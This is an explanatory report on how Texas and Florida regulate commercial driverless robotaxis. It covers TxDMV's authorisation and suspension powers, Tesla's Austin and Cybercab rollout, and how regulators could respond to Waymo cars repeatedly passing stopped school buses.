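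In Texas, anyone who carries passengers commercially without a human driver must have an authorisation and have filed an emergency plan. Failing to meet either requirement is a Class B misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. A company cannot go to jail, so the act refers to the part of the Penal Code that sets punishments for businesses.

TxDMV can ask a company for an updated copy of its statement, and the company has five calendar days to respond unless it gets an extension. If the company fails to respond, TxDMV can suspend or revoke its authorisation immediately, but must promptly restore it once the company provides the document.

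The power over dangerous cars is slower to use. TxDMV must first determine that a car is "not in safe operational condition" and that operating it endangers the public. Under the act, operation endangers the public only if it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Texas law limits that term to injuries that create a substantial risk of death or cause harm such as death, permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss of a bodily function. A robotaxi that regularly blocks a junction would probably not meet the test.

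TxDMV must then send the company its evidence and give it a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the company does so and certifies how, the process ends. If not, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke or cancel the authorisation, or to restrict how the car operates. The company can ask TxDMV to review that decision and then request a hearing before a separate state office.

Apart from the paperwork power, this is the only way TxDMV can stop or restrict an authorised car. The department has told companies that the act lets it regulate each vehicle individually, not as "a unit of a fleet". A software fault affects every car that runs the same version, so TxDMV might have to list hundreds of vehicles in one notice. The act does not forbid that, but a company could dispute whether evidence about one car proves anything about another.

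### Tesla's steps in Texas

Tesla launched in Austin under the 2017 law and brought in the Cybercab under the 2025 law.

| Date | Step | Rules that applied |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Austin opens, with safety monitors | 2017 law |
| August 2025 | Tesla obtains a Texas ride-hailing licence | Ride-hailing part of the 2025 act, from 1 September |
| January 2026 | First Austin rides without a monitor | 2017 law for driverless operation |
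| 28 May 2026 | Tesla holds an authorisation covering 42 Model Ys | 2025 law |
| By July 2026 | Service without monitors in Dallas and Houston | 2025 law from 28 May, 2017 law for any earlier rides |
| 3 September 2026 | Cybercab service begins in Austin | 2025 law |
| 19 November 2026 | Cybercab service begins in Dallas | 2025 law |

The ride-hailing licence came first because the delay until May 2026 applied only to subchapter J. The rule classifying driverless ride services as TNCs took effect on 1 September 2025. Tesla Robotaxi LLC had its licence by 8 August, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025). The licence ran until 6 August 2026, CBT News reported, so Tesla needed to renew it before the Cybercab launch.

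In August 2025, the 2017 law already allowed cars to drive without a human, and this licence did not add to that permission. Press accounts confused the two. CBT News reported that the licence allowed Tesla to remove its safety drivers. A reporter interviewed for Texas Standard's *Tesla gets state permit to operate its robotaxi service in Texas* thought Tesla first needed an authorisation from TxDMV, which was not yet compulsory. Tesla kept its monitors for another five months by choice.

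The dates for Dallas and Houston are less certain. By late July 2026 Tesla was counting miles without a monitor in three Florida cities and three Texas cities, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Any paid driverless ride in the Texas cities after 28 May needed an authorisation, regardless of when the service had opened.

The Miami Herald reported that Tesla's 42 Model Ys received approval on the day the new requirements took effect. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) noted that this was the first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet, almost a year after the launch there, and that Waymo had registered 577 vehicles. Florida has no comparable register, so estimates of the Miami fleet depend on riders recording licence plates.

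*Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reports that Tesla was testing Cybercabs in Austin by 1 July. It is unclear whether the testing required an authorisation, because the requirement covers transporting passengers or goods for a commercial enterprise, and an empty test car arguably transports neither. When Austin asked TxDMV about testing, the department said only that the answer depended on the facts.

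The requirement clearly covered the public launch on 3 September, when Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). By late November, Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026), an article on a small technology site. Riders had logged only 518 of them, so a listed car is not necessarily in service.

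### Florida and Texas side by side

The table compares the rules for a commercial service with no human driver.

| Question | Florida | Texas, 2017 law | Texas, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | None | None | Authorisation from TxDMV |
| Evidence required | Proof of insurance at registration and a federal certification label | None sent to a regulator | Signed statement that each car meets six conditions |
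| Data recorder | No requirement in the autonomous-vehicle sections | Required | Required |
| First-responder plan | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Power to stop a service | No dedicated procedure | No dedicated procedure | TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict |
| Local rules | Barred, with exceptions for airports and seaports | Barred | Barred |
| Insurance minimum | $1 million whenever the car is logged on with its system engaged | State minimum for the vehicle | Same as for a human ride-hailing driver |
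| Operator for traffic law | The engaged system, with no one named to receive tickets | Owner of the driving system | The engaged system, with tickets going to the authorisation holder |
| Cars without controls | Disputed reading of section 319.145 | Exempt from irrelevant state equipment rules since 2021 | Same exemption, and two-door cars allowed |

Florida has stricter insurance requirements than Texas while a car waits for a request. Texas applies its rules for human ride-hailing drivers, which require $1 million in coverage during a ride but less while the car waits.

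Both states' rules for the Cybercab depend on federal law, but in different ways. Florida requires that the manufacturer has certified the car, so a finding against Tesla would probably leave existing cars registered. Texas requires an automated driving system "in compliance with" federal law, including the safety standards, which seems to require actual compliance. Tesla could argue that its driving system complied and only the rest of the car did not. That is a fair reading of the text, but an odd one because the condition mentions the vehicle safety standards.

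A federal finding might also let TxDMV act quickly. The department could ask Tesla for an updated statement that each Cybercab still met the condition on federal law, and Tesla would have five days to sign one. If Tesla refused, TxDMV could suspend its authorisation immediately without showing that anyone was likely to be hurt. If Tesla signed based on its own reading of the law, the power to suspend over a missing statement would not clearly let TxDMV reject that reading.

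### A fleet that passes stopped school buses

Suppose a company's robotaxis repeatedly drive past school buses that have their stop arms out and red lights flashing, but nobody has been hurt. Waymo's robotaxis did something close to this in Austin.

In a letter in an NHTSA investigation file, the Austin school district reported 19 violations by Waymo cars in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates had solved the problem. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

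On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Waymo refused. It believed its latest update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Texas's 2017 rules still applied, so there was no state authorisation for an agency to suspend.

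#### In Texas under the 2025 law

Police could cite the authorisation holder for each violation, but the fine would not take the car off the road. TxDMV could take cars off the road if it found that they were unsafe and likely to cause serious bodily injury.

TxDMV would have a reasonable argument, because a car that hits a child can easily kill and the stop arm is there to protect children crossing the road. The company would reply that its cars had passed many buses without injuring anyone, so an injury was possible but not likely. TxDMV's guidance to police refers to driving that "could result" in serious injury, which is an easier test to meet than the statute's "likely", so a company contesting a suspension would insist on the statute's wording.

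The requirement that the car be unsafe might also cause problems. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo could have argued that its car was in safe condition and that a person had made the mistake. TxDMV could have replied that a car is unsafe if it passes a stop arm because a worker gave it a wrong answer.

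If TxDMV made the finding, the process might run as follows. The 14-day correction period is an assumption, because the act requires only a "reasonable period".

1. **1 October.** TxDMV sends the company its evidence and gives it until 15 October to correct the problem.
2. **16 October.** The company has not corrected it, so TxDMV issues a decision to suspend the authorisation for the affected cars.
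3. **27 October.** If the company has not asked for a review, the suspension takes effect.
4. **5 November.** If the company asked for a review on the last permitted day and TxDMV took all ten days to answer, the suspension takes effect now.
5. **4 January.** If the company also requested a hearing, the state must hold it by this date. Otherwise the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

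The suspension would therefore begin about four to five weeks after the first notice. At the rate the Austin district reported, the fleet would pass another six to eight buses in that time. TxDMV could act sooner by giving the company only a day or two to correct the fault, but that might not be a reasonable period for a software change.

The department could impose a narrower restriction by barring the cars from operating while school buses are running, as the Austin district wanted. That would require the same finding and steps.

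TxDMV might save time by using its power over paperwork to ask for a new statement that the cars are capable of obeying traffic law. It has told companies it may do this when it suspects a safety problem. If the company had evidence that its software could not recognise stop arms, its lawyers might hesitate to let anyone sign. But a company that believed its latest update worked would sign, and TxDMV would then need the slower process.

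#### In Florida

Miami police could stop individual cars, but Florida has no permit to suspend, and neither the city nor the county could ban the cars during school hours.

In Florida, a state agency would have to ask a court for an injunction on the ground that the cars were not capable of obeying traffic law. If a judge saw an immediate danger to children, an injunction might come within days, faster than the Texas process. It might also take months or fail, because section 319.145 does not specify a remedy and no Florida court appears to have ordered a robotaxi fleet off the road under it. Unlike the Texas finding, this ground would not require the agency to prove that serious injury was likely, although the danger would matter to a judge deciding whether to act urgently.

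#### Under federal law

NHTSA has the same power in both states, and the Waymo case shows how long the process can take. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2025. In late November, a few days after the district's request, Tanya Topka, the director of its defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at school times or planned to, but did not order it to stop. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December for software it had already updated.

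In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations the agency identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. More than a year after the first investigation began, NHTSA does not appear to have ordered the fleet off the road.

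### Real check or self-declaration

The best argument that the Texas authorisation is mainly a self-declaration is that the law limits what TxDMV can require from companies. The City of Dallas wanted applicants to submit their crash history, but TxDMV replied that the law did not let it require this. Austin wanted companies to report when they removed a car's controls, changed its top speed or made a major change to its operational design domain. TxDMV replied that it could require those reports only if a change affected the signed statement or the emergency plan.

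The Cybercab is the clearest example. According to Hale, Tesla added a record 285 of them to the Texas list on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, while NHTSA was still investigating the car's federal certification. If the count is right, state employees are unlikely to have examined the cars that day. Texas lets companies maintain their own lists of vehicles, and Tesla, which is also the manufacturer, states that each car complies with federal law.

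The correction process also relies on the company's word. Under the Texas procedure, Waymo could have certified its November 2025 school-bus update and described what it had changed, and TxDMV might have closed the case. The act also requires the company to actually correct the problem, so TxDMV could act if the violations continued. But the department would learn that the update had failed only after more cars had illegally passed school buses.

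Some people who deal with the cars want continuing checks. Ufuk Topcu, who directs the Center for Autonomy at the University of Texas, favours a certification that measures how the cars perform over time, including in rare situations, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026). Matt McElearney, a captain in the Austin Fire Department, told Axios that emergency crews had repeatedly reported cars that failed to recognise hand signals or school bus stop arms. Waymo says it already monitors its cars and finds problems well before they appear in incident reports or on social media. That may be true, but the public has to trust the company on this, and the school-bus violations continued after Waymo thought it had solved them.

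The strongest argument that the Texas authorisation is a real check is that the state can take it away. A detailed review at the start might add little, because no official can reliably judge a driving system from an application. It may matter more that Texas knows which company runs each car, can hold that company to a signed statement and can stop the service without asking a court. Operating without authorisation is a crime. A suspension would cost a company with hundreds of cars in Texas a great deal of money, so the threat of one could be enough to make it correct a fault quickly.

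California offers some support for this view. In November 2026 Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every city it served after two incidents led California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). This shows that a state regulator's intervention can affect a company's service well beyond that state. The case is weaker evidence about Texas, where TxDMV must show that serious injury is likely and give the company time to correct the problem before it can act.

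TxDMV does not appear to have suspended, revoked or restricted any robotaxi company's authorisation by early December 2026. It had held these powers for only about six months, and a company that corrected a fault after receiving a notice might not have attracted publicity. The school-bus problem may also have eased before the department gained its powers, since Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny. For now, the application is a self-declaration. The power to withdraw permission is the main difference from Florida, but it is untested and covers only the most serious dangers.
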